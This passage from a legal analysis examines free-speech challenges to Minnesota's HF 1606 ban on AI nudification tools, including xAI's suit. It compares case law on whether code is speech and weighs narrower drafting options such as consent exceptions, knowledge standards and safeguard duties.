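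Later courts have relied heavily on that distinction. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Minnesota also cites *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), about code for 3D-printed guns. In its July brief, the state described the decision as finding that the plaintiff had not alleged that the code was expressive, which leaves room for another programmer to bring a better case. In its August brief, the state described the decision more broadly, as holding that such code is not expressive.

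A court could use these decisions to separate publishing code from running a service. A researcher who posts source code for redrawing part of a photo, with notes on how it works, is communicating with other programmers, who can study and criticize it. The customer of a nudification website sends a photo and receives a nude without ever seeing the code, so the site's owner has little claim to be communicating through software. Open-weight models fall between the two. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers like a program, but researchers learn from them by running and altering the model.

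HF 1606 covers downloads as well as online services. But its exemption for tools that require technical skill largely protects raw source code, which most people can't use without such skill. A researcher whose program can nudify people, among other uses, would lose this protection if she added a simple installer for her colleagues.

Even if a court decides that Grok's software is not speech, xAI can still argue that the pictures it produces are. In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), the Eighth Circuit considered a Minnesota ban on filming children in a park without consent. It held that officials could not apply the ban to a woman who was documenting a public controversy. The court treated making a recording as a step toward speech, which suggests that the Constitution can protect a picture before anyone shares it. But she was recording real events, and such recordings give the public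 information that a fake nude of a private person does not.

### Narrower ways to write the law

Minnesota could reduce the risk to lawful speech by changing the law's wording, but each change would let some abuse through or make the law harder to enforce.

| Change | Speech it would protect | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for consent | Sexual images that adults want of themselves | Simplicity, since companies would have to verify consent and abusers might fake it |
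| Knowledge requirement | Lawful edits that companies would otherwise block out of fear | Liability for images a company never noticed |
| Duty to adopt safeguards | Most ordinary photo editing | Compensation for victims whose images got past a good filter |
| Ban only on tools built mainly to nudify | Nearly all general editing | Control over products like Grok |
| Ban only on nudity and sexual acts | Shirtless satire and swimwear | Protection from fake bikini pictures |
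| Exception for satire, news and art | Political and artistic images | Certainty, since abusers would call their pictures jokes |

The drawbacks of a consent exception depend on who has to prove consent. If a victim must prove that she never agreed, a website could defend itself just by having customers tick a box saying that she did. A company that must prove consent itself would have to check before making the picture. Few companies would want to collect identity documents for this, so most would probably go on refusing, but the state would no longer be forbidding pictures of consenting adults.

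A knowledge requirement would answer xAI's objection about strict liability most directly. Minnesota's own election deepfake law applies to someone who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Texas's nudification law is narrower than HF 1606 and makes an owner liable if it knew there was no consent or failed to remove the material promptly. But requiring actual knowledge would give companies a reason not to look for abuse, and a company whose service makes a picture in seconds would rarely know about it in time to stop it. The "reasonably should know" standard avoids most of this problem, because a company that had seen thousands of abusive requests could hardly say it had no reason to expect more.

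A duty to adopt safeguards fits general-purpose generators better. If 1,000 of a million edit requests were abusive and a company's filter stopped 99% of those, the company would probably owe nothing for the ten images that got through, so it would have no reason to block the other 999,000 requests. The British and EU laws both give some weight to a maker's precautions. But officials and judges would have to decide which filters are good enough, and a cautious company might still block more than they required.

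Minnesota could also keep strict liability for services that their owners build or advertise for undressing people, and require only reasonable safeguards from everyone else. xAI's examples of family photographs and political satire would then be much less persuasive, because a careful image-editing service could allow such edits without risking $500,000 for each mistake. Owners of nudification apps would try to pass them off as general image editors, as some already do in the app stores, so prosecutors would have to show an app's purpose from its design, advertising and actual use.
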